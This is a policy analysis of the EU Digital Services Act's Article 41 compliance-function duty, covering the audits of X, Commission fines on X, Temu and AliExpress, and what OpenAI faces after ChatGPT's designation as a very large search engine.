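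An auditor could test the function's influence without waiting for new rules. It could compare the function's advice with the finished product, as a director or internal auditor might, and ask both the compliance officer and the product manager to explain each outcome. A negative conclusion on Article 35(1) would be a good reason to do this, because it should raise reasonable doubt about the officers who were supposed to ensure that risk-mitigation measures were taken. The work might take a few weeks. Setting a pass mark would be difficult, because a function may win every argument by choosing easy ones, or lose most of them and still have prevented the worst launch of the year.

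## A worked example: two audits of the function at X

Two unrelated firms audited the compliance function at X, formerly Twitter, one after the other. FTI Consulting covered the first year of the duty, from 24 August 2023 to 23 August 2024, and BDO covered the next ten months, to 30 June 2025. The same Dublin company provided X throughout, although it changed its name from Twitter International to X Internet Unlimited Company in April 2025. Successive audits by different firms are rare. DSA Observatory counts only X and AliExpress as having changed auditors among the nineteen services with two rounds of reports by late 2025.

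FTI Consulting and BDO both passed X on all seven paragraphs of Article 41. The table sets out the conclusions and main evidence in FTI's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* and BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report*.

| Paragraph of Article 41 | FTI Consulting, 2023–24 | BDO, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Independent function with authority | Positive, though the business delayed the function's requests | Positive: structure approved by the board, with a reporting line to it |
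| 2. Qualified, independent head | Positive with comments: officer appointed in March 2024, reporting to the chief executive | Positive: suitability assessment by the board |
| 3. The officers' six tasks | Positive: X had assigned each task | Positive: X had assigned each task |
| 4. Contact details for regulators | Positive | Positive |
| 5. Governance arrangements | Positive: function "suitably empowered" | Positive: document making the board responsible |
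| 6. Yearly approval of risk strategies | Positive: papers sent to the Commission, late | Positive: document showing the board's approval |
| 7. The board's time, involvement and resources | Positive with comments: redacted papers, no evidence on resources | Positive: documents on the board's involvement, a list with job titles |

### FTI's doubts about authority

X set up a compliance function for the DSA in 2023, but it did not appoint the compliance officer whom FTI met until March 2024, about seven months after the duty began and in the same month the audit started. FTI commented under paragraph 2 that it had limited visibility of the function's earlier state. It was satisfied with the officer's experience and with the charter's rule on removal.

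The officer reported to the chief executive, which FTI counted in X's favour as a direct line to the company's leadership. But paragraph 2 requires direct reporting to the management body, normally the board. FTI may have accepted the arrangement because of the looser wording of *DSA Recital 99*, under which the head reports to "the management", but a recital can't relax the article's requirement. If the chief executive was the officer's only reporting line, X did not meet paragraph 2, and FTI should have raised the problem in its comment.

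Under paragraph 1, FTI wrote that it was unclear whether the function had sufficient authority and stature, because there had been "numerous delays from the Business" after the function made requests. FTI thought the delays could plausibly reflect a company adapting to new rules. It then gave a positive conclusion without comment or recommendation.

The delays may have had an innocent cause, but the function could still have lacked authority, because product teams adapting to a new law still respond first to the people they can't ignore. FTI also based its "high level of assurance" partly on how openly the compliance function had given it information. That shows that compliance staff cooperated with FTI, but paragraph 1 depends on whether the rest of the company cooperated with compliance staff.

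Under paragraph 5, FTI no longer expressed this doubt and was satisfied "to a high level of assurance" that the function was independent and suitably empowered to do its job. The two passages can just about be reconciled. Paragraph 5 concerns the board's arrangements, and FTI tested it by looking for defined roles and formal records, so "empowered" may mean that the officer had the right powers on paper. Paragraph 1 would then cover whether those powers worked. On that question, FTI had evidence against X and stated none for it beyond policies and interviews, so at least a comment was warranted.

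FTI put the point more strongly in the summary at the front of its report, writing that the function "experienced challenges in asserting its authority" and needed more influence over decisions. A director who read only the summary would think that FTI had found a weakness, even though its conclusion on paragraph 1 was that X met all the requirements.

Several of the other conclusions also rest on weak or misplaced evidence. For paragraph 3, FTI's stated test covered only whether X had assigned the six tasks to the compliance officer and the function, not whether they had carried them out. One of those tasks is to ensure effective measures against systemic risks, and in the same report FTI found X's measures ineffective and gave a negative conclusion on Article 35(1).

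Paragraph 6 requires the board to approve the risk strategies. FTI justified its positive conclusion by saying that X had sent the required documents to the Commission, though after the deadline. This does not show that the board approved the strategies, since a company can send a regulator documents that its directors have never discussed.

Paragraph 7 has the opposite problem. FTI described the gap in its evidence accurately but gave a conclusion anyway. It had asked for records of how X approved and reviewed the risk assessment, and X supplied them with management's actions redacted. X supplied nothing on resources. FTI wrote that it could not reach reasonable assurance about the board's involvement, but it chose "positive with comments" because it had seen no evidence of a breach. Auditors need reasonable assurance for a positive conclusion as well as a negative one, so "no conclusion"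 would have been the consistent choice. FTI made that choice on Article 34(3), where it could not verify that X had kept the documents behind its risk assessments.

### What X had to answer

FTI made only one recommendation on Article 41, which was that X keep full minutes of all meetings that review the risk assessment. X agreed in its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024) and promised that board minutes would "specifically capture discussion around risk assessment reviews when they occur", starting with the next relevant meeting.

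The reply has no entry on authority or the reporting line, because FTI made no recommendation on either. It also leaves out resources, which FTI mentioned in its comment but not in its recommendation. X therefore didn't have to respond to the most serious doubt in the audit, though it answered the request for better minutes with a commitment within a month. Auditors who find a weakness but make no recommendation about it should expect the same result.

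However, X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on Article 35, saying that the Commission was investigating the same duty and might interpret it differently. Those recommendations included defining the purpose of each safeguard and testing whether it worked. A compliance officer needs roughly that information to judge the safeguards at all.

### BDO's clean result

BDO found that the head of compliance now reported directly to the Irish company's board, which had approved the structure and assessed whether the head was suitable for the post. BDO also judged from documents it inspected that the directors had approved the risk strategies, given time to risk management and taken an active part in decisions.

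BDO gathered all of this evidence by asking people questions and reading documents, which its account of each paragraph of Article 41 lists as inquiries and inspections. For most of X's other obligations it planned both tests of controls and substantive tests, but for Article 41 it planned only tests of controls. To establish that the function had sufficient authority, it questioned members of the function itself and at least one other person, whose name or title is redacted in X's public copy. BDO doesn't describe tracing any compliance request to see what happened to it.

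BDO's risk ratings show little sign that it considered which parts of the article are hard to satisfy. It rated the inherent risk as high for paragraph 4, on contact details, but as medium for the board's involvement and resources under paragraph 7, where the previous auditor had lacked evidence.

BDO reports making its inquiries throughout the audit period, which began on 24 August 2024, but it agreed its engagement letter with X only on 26 March 2025. Unless BDO started work before then, it could observe the function directly for only about three of the ten months and had to reconstruct the rest from files and people's memories.

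BDO inspected a list of job titles, apparently those of staff, and concluded that X had allocated resources to managing risks. That is more than FTI received. But a list of titles can't show whether the resources were adequate, which depends on how much work there was and how much of it was left undone.

The conclusion on paragraph 3 is the weakest of the seven. BDO gave no opinion on whether X had properly assessed its systemic risks or taken adequate measures against them, because the Commission was investigating those duties. Yet it found that X complied with paragraph 3, which requires compliance officers to ensure that both are done. BDO could reach that conclusion only by treating the paragraph as a requirement to assign those tasks to the officers. Its only checks were to read a document assigning the tasks and ask about it.

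X (2025) had nothing to address under Article 41 in its reply to BDO. It noted that BDO's overall opinion would have been "positive with comments" if the ten obligations under investigation had been excluded.

### Why the result improved

The improvement is smaller than it looks, because X passed every paragraph in both years. Two comments from the first audit are absent from the second, and BDO did not repeat one earlier doubt.

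Real reform could explain some of it. The new reporting line is good evidence of reform because it removes the conflict of reporting to the chief executive, provided that FTI described the old line correctly and the new one works as drawn. Neither auditor reports that the head of the function has used the new line to warn the board. By June 2025 the officer appointed in March 2024, if still in the post, had also had fifteen months to learn the company and build working relationships.

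Better record-keeping is the best-supported explanation for the change between the audits on paragraph 7. FTI asked for minutes, X promised them, and BDO inspected documents and found an active board. This could have happened because the directors had started to engage with risk, or because they behaved as before and the company secretary wrote more down. X promised to record discussions when they occurred, which doesn't commit the board to having more of them.

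The change of auditor also matters, though it explains less here than on the main risk duties. DSA Observatory argues that X could expect BDO to withhold opinions wherever the Commission was investigating, as BDO did on Articles 34 and 35. But Article 41 was not under investigation and FTI had been lenient on it, so if X wanted a more lenient auditor, its compliance function was probably not the reason.

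The last possible explanation is a difference in testing, though both firms relied on interviews, written statements and internal documents. FTI recorded the delays but doesn't describe any procedure designed to measure them, so it probably noticed them while waiting for evidence that the compliance function had requested from other teams. BDO may have had a smoother audit, or it may have waited just as long and thought the delays irrelevant to a test of controls. Its pages on Article 41 don't mention FTI's finding. If BDO didn't look for delays, its report is very weak evidence that the problem has gone.

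X probably improved its formal arrangements between the two audits. It is unclear whether its compliance function gained any authority over the business, and BDO's positive conclusion on paragraph 1 is very weak evidence that it did.

### What the public record cannot settle

The published reports leave out most of what an outsider would need. FTI's lists of evidence for Article 41 are blank in the public copy, and so is its analysis of whether X cooperated with the audit as Article 37(2) requires. That analysis would be the natural place to describe the delays, including how long they lasted and which teams caused them. The names of nearly all the documents BDO inspected are also blank in its report, so a reader can't tell whether BDO saw full minutes, excerpts or a policy.

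It is also unclear who ran the function in the second year. FTI's contact at X was the "Global Head Compliance", while BDO's was the "Compliance & Regulatory Legal Lead". The second title might belong to a colleague who handled the audit, or it might mean that compliance had moved closer to the legal department. In the summary of its risk assessment, X (2025) lists the "Independent Compliance Function" among the teams it relied on, alongside product engineering and legal. It does not explain whether the function wrote parts of the assessment or checked them.

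The Commission receives the unredacted reports but has resisted releasing this kind of document. When a journalist asked for X's 2023 risk assessment, the Commission refused even to consider which parts it could disclose. It argued that access could harm X's commercial interests, the investigation and the independent audit, according to Digital Watch's *European Ombudsman criticises Commission over X risk report access*. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found maladministration and recommended that the Commission reconsider. The Commission did not follow that recommendation, according to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission in refusing to disclose*.

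A third audit could help, particularly if BDO or a successor examined delays again. X had published its 2026 risk assessment by 1 December 2026, when Scott and Jahangir noted that some of the year's documents were not yet out. X must also commission a separate audit of changes it has promised to make to remedy infringements of the DSA. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with the Digital Services Act* records that the European Board for Digital Services considered X's proposed audit measures insufficient.

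### Evidence that would test authority directly

Either auditor could have tested the function's authority with records that a working compliance function should already keep:

- **Response times.** The function's log of requests shows how long each team took to give a usable answer. The same teams' response times to other departments provide a comparison.
- **Advice overruled.** The auditor should see each written objection, the name of the person who rejected it, the reasons, and whether the head took the matter to the board.
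- **Launches changed.** For each major feature, the auditor compares the plan before compliance advice with the released version.
- **Warnings to the board.** The minutes should show when the head used the direct reporting line, what the directors decided and whether the company then did it.
- **Staff and money.** The function's requests for posts and budget, set beside what it received, are better evidence of resources than a list of job titles.

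With response times, FTI could have checked its own explanation. Suppose, with invented figures, that product teams took a median of 25 days to answer compliance and 6 days to answer the finance department. If unfamiliar rules were the cause, the median for compliance should have fallen over the year as staff learned the DSA. If it was still 25 days the following summer, the teams had probably learned that nothing happened to people who answered late. BDO could have repeated the calculation a year later, so that the two audits could be compared on what matters most, how quickly product teams answer compliance.

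Response times and counts of overruled advice can mislead. Fast replies may contain nothing useful, and a low count of overruled advice may mean that the function has stopped objecting. Launches are harder to fake, because an auditor can check what changed by asking engineers, reading release records and looking at the product itself.

Grok, the AI chatbot available on X, would be a good test of the compliance function. Scott and Jahangir report that X is under investigation over the risk that Grok generated sexually explicit images of people without their consent, and that X's 2026 risk assessment treats such images mostly as a problem of content made elsewhere. An auditor could ask when the compliance function first heard about the image features, what it advised, what changed before release, and whether it accepted the risk assessment's description of the problem. If it objected and was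 overruled, the auditor could ask who overruled it and whether the directors knew.

At X, both auditors spent most of their effort on the compliance function's structure. Financial supervisors already examine more than that. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Thematic Assessment* (2026) reviewed compliance functions at investment firms. According to *Central Bank Highlights MiFID Compliance Function Weaknesses*, a summary by the law firm William Fry, the review covered the function's structure, how effectively firms planned, monitored and tested compliance, and the quality of reporting to and engagement with the board.

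## What regulators can do when the function fails

A platform can pass its audit on Article 41 and still break the rules that its compliance function is supposed to monitor. Article 41 contains no penalties of its own, so the Commission relies on the DSA's general enforcement powers. These powers are the same whether a platform ignores its head of compliance or fails to label an advertisement.

### The Commission's powers, from first question to last resort

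A case usually begins with a request for information. The Commission can send a simple request, which the company may leave unanswered, or a formal decision, which it must answer by a deadline. A misleading answer to either can lead to a fine. The Commission can also question outsiders who may have relevant information, and Article 67 expressly includes the auditors. If an auditor noticed that product teams kept the compliance function waiting, the Commission can ask for details omitted from the public report.

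By January 2026 the Commission had sent 58 requests and opened 15 investigations, according to KPMG. Most of the requests concerned risk assessment and mitigation. The next most common subjects were recommender systems, advertising and the protection of minors. KPMG does not list the compliance function among the main subjects.

Regulators can interview only people who consent. A head of compliance who has left after a dispute may be willing to talk, but one still at the company has more to lose. Inspections don't require consent. Officials can enter the premises, copy records, demand explanations of how the company is organised and question any member of staff. Inspections are probably the best way to find out whether a compliance function has influence, because officials can read its objections and the replies without the company selecting them first.

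The Commission opens formal proceedings when it suspects a breach. In urgent cases it can order interim measures, as it threatened to do over TikTok Lite. The provider can offer commitments, and if the Commission makes them binding, it closes that part of the case without deciding whether there was a breach. Otherwise the Commission sends the provider preliminary findings, considers the reply and may adopt a non-compliance decision.

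A non-compliance decision by the Commission can include a fine of up to 6% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year, if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum is 1% for offences such as misleading the Commission or refusing an inspection. A provider that ignores a decision can also face periodic penalty payments of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

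A breach of the duties reserved for very large services, which include Article 41, also leads to enhanced supervision. The provider must submit an action plan and commit to an independent audit of the measures in it. The European Board for Digital Services has a month to give its opinion, and the Commission then has another month to decide whether the plan is sufficient. For a weak compliance function, this stage could matter more than the fine, because the Commission could reject a plan that left the head of compliance reporting to the wrong person, and an auditor would later check whether the company had corrected this.

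If these measures fail and the breach continues to cause serious harm, the Commission can ask the home coordinator to step in. The coordinator can order the management body to adopt an action plan. A court can then temporarily block access to the service, but only if the breach involves a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, so a poorly designed reporting line will not be enough.

### Who is liable

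The provider is liable for breaches of Article 41, including the paragraphs on its management body. The DSA does not allow the Commission to fine directors or the head of compliance for a failed compliance function, or to ban them from holding such posts.

Only companies can be fined, except that the Commission can fine individuals acting in a professional capacity up to 1% of their annual income for giving it misleading information. It is unclear whether this covers an employed head of compliance, who would normally answer on the provider's behalf. Directors may also be liable to their company under national company law.

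Legislators copied the duties and much of the wording of Article 41 from the bank directive, but not its sanctions against individuals. For certain breaches, including a bank's failure to have the required governance arrangements, the directive requires member states to let supervisors fine a responsible person up to €5 million and temporarily ban that person from working in banks.

It makes sense not to penalise the head of compliance personally, since that person can object to a launch but not stop it. Sparing directors is harder to defend, because they decide how much authority and money the function gets. A director who ignores a warning risks the company's money and perhaps a reputation, but little else.

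### No known case under Article 41

As of early December 2026, no DSA fine, binding commitment or announced formal proceeding is known to be based on Article 41. By the end of July 2026, the Commission had imposed three DSA fines, on X, Temu and AliExpress, all for breaches of other articles.

The Commission imposed the first fine, €120 million, on X in December 2025. PPC Land's *EU fines AliExpress 550 million euros over unsafe product failures* (2026) summarises the grounds as transparency violations, including a deceptive verification system and an inadequate advertising repository. The repository is public, so a compliance officer could have found its faults by trying to use it. Either X's compliance function missed them, or it reported them and the company didn't act. The Commission's case did not depend on which happened. Both of X's auditors had passed the function.

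The European Commission fined Temu, a Chinese-owned marketplace, €200 million in May 2026 for a poor risk assessment. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the assessment "underestimates concrete risks" and was "not grounded in solid evidence", according to The Brussels Times' *EU hits Temu with largest-ever fine under Digital Services Act*. Article 41 makes compliance officers responsible for ensuring that the company identifies and properly reports its risks, so Virkkunen's criticism could almost describe a failed compliance function. The Commission, however, treated the problem as a failure of the company's risk assessment.

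Press releases are summaries, and the Commission may have asked about compliance functions in requests it never publicised. But other companies can't learn from unpublished questions what "independent" or "sufficient authority" means.

### AliExpress: commitments first, then a record fine

AliExpress, a marketplace owned by the Chinese group Alibaba, had 193 million European users in 2025. The Commission sent it formal information requests in November 2023 and January 2024, and opened proceedings on 14 March 2024.

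On 18 June 2025 the Commission closed most of the original concerns by accepting commitments from AliExpress on matters such as complaint handling, advertising, traders' identity and researchers' access to data. It also reached a preliminary finding that AliExpress had not properly assessed and reduced the risk of illegal products. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts commitments offered by AliExpress under the Digital Services Act* reproduces the announcement, which cites Articles 34 and 35 as the legal basis.

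AliExpress's commitments created a monitoring system that resembles part of a compliance function. According to the European Commission's *Commission makes AliExpress’ commitments under the Digital Services Act binding* (2025), a dedicated team inside AliExpress must check for five years whether the company carries out each commitment and whether the commitment works. The company must use the results in its risk assessments and make them available to its auditors. The company also reports to an independent Monitoring Trustee, who gives the Commission an opinion in November 2025, after the first and second years, and whenever something unusual happens.

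It is unclear from the announcement whether the dedicated team is part of the Article 41 function. If it is separate, AliExpress has two units monitoring some of the same duties. The trustee is the more important addition. A head of compliance can warn the board under Article 41, but the warning may go no further. The trustee, who is outside the company, regularly reviews AliExpress's reports on its own monitoring under the commitments and can tell the Commission if they look wrong.

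Chapman (2025), in *Lessons From AliExpress' Binding Commitments Under EU's Digital Services Act*, welcomed the internal team but argued that it needed measurable benchmarks and external verification. One commitment was to provide a clearly labelled button for reporting illegal content. Without a benchmark, the team could mark this commitment as fulfilled once the button exists. A benchmark could require the team to show, for example, that nine out of ten test users found the button within a minute.

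The second half of the case ended on 20 July 2026, when the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million, the largest DSA fine until then. The European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) refers to failures to assess and mitigate risks but does not mention the compliance function. Even so, most of the findings concern problems a compliance officer should have noticed. The table lists the main findings, as PPC Land and the law firm Lewis Silkin report them, with the part of Article 41 each relates to and a check that could have exposed it.

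| Commission's finding | Related duty in Article 41 | Check that could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| AliExpress did not properly assess whether it had enough staff to review suspect products | Board must allocate adequate resources (paragraph 7) | Compare the number of cases with the time each one takes |
| It overestimated how well its detection system worked | Officers must ensure proper reporting of risks (paragraph 3) | Search the site for illegal products without using the system |
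| It relied on a single indicator that did not properly measure whether illegal products appeared or came back | Same | Ask what the indicator would miss |
| Detected products stayed online for weeks, and penalised shops stayed open | Officers must ensure effective measures (paragraph 3) | Follow a sample of cases from detection to removal |
| Traders avoided checks by listing products in the wrong category | Same | Look for risky products in lightly checked categories |

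The finding about the single indicator is the most instructive, although the announcement does not identify the indicator. Suppose a marketplace has 1,000 illegal listings, detects 500 of them and removes 495. It can truthfully report that it removes 99% of the illegal listings it detects, while 505 remain on sale. A board that saw only the 99% would have no reason to pay for more moderators. The Commission itself tested what shoppers could find, and many illegal products had been recommended or advertised to them before removal.

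These findings don't prove that AliExpress breached Article 41. The compliance function may have been too small to run such checks, which would suggest a breach of paragraph 1, or it may have had the staff and never run them, which would suggest a breach of paragraph 3. The head of compliance may also have warned the board about all of it, and the directors may have decided not to act. In that case the officers would have done their job, but the directors would have trouble showing that they had allocated adequate resources. The Commission didn't need to choose between these explanations, because the company was liable under Articles 34 and 35 in any case.

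### The company's reply, the appeal and the action plan

AliExpress called the fine disproportionate and objected that the amount did not reflect its "established framework" or the improvements it had made (quoted in Corder, 2026, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*). The point about improvements has some merit, since the company had been working under binding commitments for a year by then. The Commission did consider mitigating circumstances, including the novelty of the DSA, and it counted the breach as lasting at least until June 2025, when those commitments began.

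The reference to an established framework is a weaker argument, because the Commission had found that the framework produced bad information. According to Retail Insight Network, Alibaba's head of international government affairs, Eric Pelletier, was more modest before members of the European Parliament. He told them that "we have much more work to do", including on illegal listings that reappear and on closing offending sellers' shops faster.

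Corder quotes AliExpress as "considering all available options", but *AliExpress hit with record EU fine* (Oelofse, 2026) reports that the company planned to appeal. AliExpress had two months and ten days from notification to challenge the decision at the EU's General Court, so the deadline probably fell around the end of September. No report of an appeal seems to have appeared by early December, although the court often publishes notice of a new case weeks after receiving it.

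The action plan was due on 20 October 2026. If AliExpress delivered it on time, the Board's opinion was due by about 20 November and the Commission's decision is due by about 20 December. Neither the plan nor the opinion seems to be public.

Temu's case suggests that the timetable is realistic. Its plan was due on 28 August, and the Commission backed it on 26 October (Euronews, *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan*, 2026). The Board's view may carry limited weight, since the Commission accepted X's plan after further clarifications despite the Board's objections (Jahangir, *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*, 2026).

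An ambitious plan from AliExpress would cover the compliance function as well as the moderators. It could give the function the right to run its own tests of the detection system and send the results to the board without product managers editing them first. The Commission could press for this even without a finding under Article 41, because the plan has to remedy the poor risk assessment and an independent check on the company's figures would help.

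### What the auditors had concluded

KPMG audited AliExpress in the first round, which covered the year to mid-2024. KPMG noted in its own comparison that AliExpress was one of three services that received an overall disclaimer or no overall opinion in that round, mainly because of the Commission's proceedings. The comparison doesn't give AliExpress's result on Article 41, and AliExpress could be the unnamed service that failed on paragraph 2 that year.

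The second round of audits is clearer. Only one platform failed on Article 41, and it was probably Wikipedia. AliExpress's compliance function therefore probably did not fail on any paragraph of the article. KPMG names the only four services that did not receive a negative overall opinion, and AliExpress is not among them, so its overall opinion was negative. Most services received a negative opinion, so AliExpress's would hardly have alarmed anyone.

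Around mid-2025, an auditor had probably accepted AliExpress's compliance function, while the Commission was concluding that the company had too few moderators and had misjudged how well its safeguards worked. Both could be correct, because the auditor would have examined the function's structure and paperwork, while the Commission's staff looked for counterfeit goods and unsafe toys. But anyone who had taken a passed audit on Article 41 as a sign that the company understood its risks would have been misled.

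### Does Article 41 need its own cases?

The argument for not enforcing Article 41 is that the Commission can already punish failures that harm consumers, such as the sale of dangerous toys, and a company's internal organisation does not harm them in itself. Officials could show that AliExpress's safeguards had failed by searching the site, without having to persuade a court of what "sufficient authority, stature and resources" means. Large fines also give every board a reason to listen to its head of compliance, and each company can decide how to organise that. The AliExpress decision also dealt with staffing, one of the subjects of Article 41, by treating it as part of the risk assessment.

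Enforcing the article directly also risks producing more paperwork, as audits can. A platform fined for a weak compliance function might only write a longer charter and give its head of compliance a more senior title.

But outcome cases come late. AliExpress's duties began in August 2023 and the fine came almost three years later, whereas an independent compliance function is supposed to catch problems before launch. Outcome cases also work best for harms that officials can find with a search or a test purchase. Officials can't detect risks such as damage to civic debate that way, so they have to rely much more on the company to assess those risks honestly. Article 41 is the main rule that protects the people who check that internal process.

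The lack of cases also leaves auditors with no ruling to apply. Until the Commission or a court issues one, companies can keep using their own definitions of independence and involvement.

Enforcing only Articles 34 and 35 may weaken the compliance function. The Commission has to show intention or negligence before it can fine a company, and an ignored warning from the head of compliance is about the best evidence it could find. Company lawyers know this, and may encourage the head to raise problems by phone rather than in writing. An Article 41 case would encourage written warnings, because a company with serious breaches and no such warnings would have to explain what its compliance function had been doing.

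On balance, the argument for some direct enforcement is stronger, provided that the Commission chooses its cases carefully. It could add Article 41 to an existing investigation when the evidence already shows that a board left its safety teams understaffed or that the company's figures were not independently tested. The extra charge would make the case slower and easier to challenge in court, so it would not be worth adding every time. The Commission could also bring a few small cases on the article's clearest rules, where it would not have to argue over the meaning of vague terms. For example, one information request could have established whether X's compliance officer really reported to the chief executive instead of the board.

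## Setting up the function at an AI developer: OpenAI and ChatGPT

ChatGPT is the first generative AI service to face the DSA's strictest duties, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. Its maker, OpenAI, therefore has to build a compliance function for a product unlike most that existing functions monitor. ChatGPT writes its own answers instead of mainly distributing what other people post, as a social network does.

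OpenAI had about ten months' warning before the Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) reports that in October 2025 OpenAI disclosed an average of 120.4 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature, far above the 45 million threshold. By the time of designation, the reported figure was 159.1 million, an average that Search Engine Journal dates to the six months ending in March. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page now gives 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September. All three figures count people who use search, not everyone who chats with ChatGPT, and this difference affects how much of the product the compliance function can cover.

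### Why a chatbot counts as a search engine

The European Commission reasoned that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as an online search engine because it is an AI system that responds to users' prompts and queries, "including by searching the web". Article 3(j) of the DSA defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets users enter queries to search, in principle, all websites, and that returns results "in any format". Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining VLOSE* that this wording does not require a list of links.

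The word "intermediary" in the definition is hard to apply to ChatGPT. The DSA describes intermediaries as companies that transmit, cache or host information from other people. Ordinary search engines fit this description awkwardly, and a service that composes the answer itself fits it worse. According to The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*, João Pedro Quintais, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, sees ChatGPT as part search engine, part online platform and part something closer to a publisher of its own content. The DSA has no category for the publisher part.

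Platform law generally shields companies from liability for what their users upload. The Next Web argues that calling ChatGPT a platform would have implied that a model's output is also someone else's content, and so might have given OpenAI that shield for text its own product wrote. A Commission source told Agence Europe that ChatGPT resembles a search engine because it can send people to a website, and that the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT were built into a social network, as Grok is.

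The label also changes what the compliance officers have to monitor. Rijo notes that the platform duties in Articles 16 to 28 do not apply to a service that is only a search engine. These include the duty to protect minors in Article 28. Protecting minors at ChatGPT under the DSA therefore depends mainly on the general duties to assess and reduce risks, so the officers' task of "ensuring" that the company meets those duties is more important at OpenAI than at Instagram or TikTok.

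Christel Schaldemose, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the DSA, objects that ChatGPT is "much more than a search engine". She fears that the risks of the chatbot itself, such as emotional dependency and manipulative design, fall outside the DSA's strictest duties. Whether they do depends on how far the designation extends beyond search.

### The timetable

The European Commission gives OpenAI until January 2027, while PPC Land (2026) puts the deadline at the end of December. The exact day depends on when the Commission notified the company. Four months from 31 August is 31 December, so OpenAI should work to that date. An outside candidate with three months' notice would have had to resign by the end of September to start by then.

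| Step | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Designation | 31 August 2026 | Commission's announcement |
| Function in place and head's name sent to both regulators | 31 December 2026 or early January 2027 | Four months after notification |
| First risk assessment; public archive of advertisements | Same day | Duties begin |
| First transparency report under the stricter rules | About the end of February 2027 | Two months after duties begin |
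| Second risk assessment | By about the end of December 2027 | At least once a year |
| First audit report | About January 2028 | Estimate from Google's first audit |
| First risk assessment and audit published | By about April 2028 | Three months after the audit report arrives |

The last two dates assume that OpenAI's first audit covers a full year, as X's did, and that the report arrives about a month later, as Google's did. If so, OpenAI will have to finish its second risk assessment before the public can read the first. The Commission receives each assessment much earlier than the public does, so it could object to the first in time to affect the second.

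Advertising may be the compliance function's first serious test. OpenAI began showing advertisements to some European users of ChatGPT in August 2026, choosing them by conversation topic, general location and device type, according to PPC Land. It left personalisation for later. People tell ChatGPT about illnesses, debts and marriages, so using those conversations to build advertising profiles could seriously affect their privacy. If OpenAI introduces personalisation after its duties under the Act begin, the head of compliance could argue strongly that the impact is "critical" and that Article 34 requires an assessment before launch.

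### A small Irish company with a very large service

OpenAI Ireland Limited became the direct provider of OpenAI's services to EU users on 15 February 2024, according to The Currency, so its board is the natural management body under Article 41. The company's *Abridged Financial Statements* for 2024 list four directors, though the board may have changed since. The directors should first pass a resolution naming themselves as the management body, a step that some platforms missed in their first year.

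The accounts also show how much the company depends on its American parent. In 2024 it qualified as a small company under Irish law and earned its revenue through a "cost-plus" arrangement, in which the parent covers its costs and adds a margin. This structure is common in multinational groups and doesn't prove that the board is passive. But the board must allocate adequate resources to managing risk, and if the directors decide that ChatGPT needs twenty more people to test its answers in smaller European languages, the parent will probably have to pay for them.

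The directors can't retrain a model, but they could decide which model European users get, so a written agreement between the subsidiary and its parent should cover changes of model. It could give the Irish board advance notice of any new default model, the results of the tests run on it, and the right to keep the old model in the EU until the board has dealt with the head's objections. Without that right, the board could have no practical way to act on the information it receives.

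According to the accounts, employees, including senior executives, take part in a group-wide share plan, so the board would also have to make an exception when setting the head of compliance's pay.

### The head and OpenAI's existing safety committees

OpenAI already has two bodies that review the safety of its models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that criticised OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, describes both in a report on how the company has kept the promises it made to state attorneys general.

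The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI's business. It can require safety measures and stop the release of a model. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally asked for a delay, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. The Safety Advisory Group, which has a more technical role, works under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks from its models. The group determines which threats to consider, whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient.

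Neither the committee nor the advisory group can replace the Article 41 function. The function must report to the management body of the provider, OpenAI Ireland, but the committee is part of the nonprofit. The advisory group helps decide on the safeguards that the compliance function is supposed to check. The framework's critical thresholds concern biological and chemical research, cyberattacks and AI research, whereas the risks in Article 34 include those to elections, minors and media pluralism.

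The head of compliance should report to the Irish board, read the advisory group's assessments, and send the committee a copy of any warning about a model's release. Copying the committee would be valuable because it can stop a launch, a power Article 41 doesn't give the head. But OpenAI hasn't said publicly what it counts as a "safety and security" decision, so the committee could treat a warning about election answers as outside its remit. Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the nonprofit has staff dedicated to overseeing the company, so part-time board members would have to read the warnings themselves.

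If product managers argue that a model doesn't need another review because it has already passed a safety review, the head of compliance should ask which harms that review covered. A model that is useless for planning a cyberattack can still keep a lonely fifteen-year-old up late into the night talking to it.

### No public appointment

As of early December 2026, OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced a head of compliance under Article 41, advertised the post or made any statement about the function. Its DSA page lists contact points for authorities and users but not a head of compliance. OpenAI may have appointed someone and told only the regulators, since the law does not require it to publish the name.

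The closest public evidence of the function at OpenAI is a job advertisement from before the designation. OpenAI's *Senior Counsel, AI & Product Compliance* describes a lawyer in San Francisco who leads compliance with the DSA, the EU's AI Act and Britain's Online Safety Act. The lawyer designs controls and processes with product teams, partly so that the teams can "move quickly while managing risk responsibly". A post in Dublin, advertised on Stripes' job board in January 2026, involves resolving users' complaints and regulatory inquiries.

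A head of compliance would need people in both jobs but should not hold either. As head of compliance, the lawyer would be checking controls they had designed, from inside a legal department that also has to defend the company. If OpenAI gives its existing DSA lawyer the title to meet the deadline, the board should move the design work to someone else or treat the appointment as temporary. OpenAI can't put all the blame on the short deadline. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* advises companies nearing the threshold to start before designation, and OpenAI passed the threshold at least ten months before designation.

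### How much of ChatGPT the function reaches

The function monitors compliance with the DSA, so its scope depends on how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. On a narrow reading, the designation covers only search. The Next Web explains that the strict duties would then apply when a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but might not apply to a conversation about whom to vote for.

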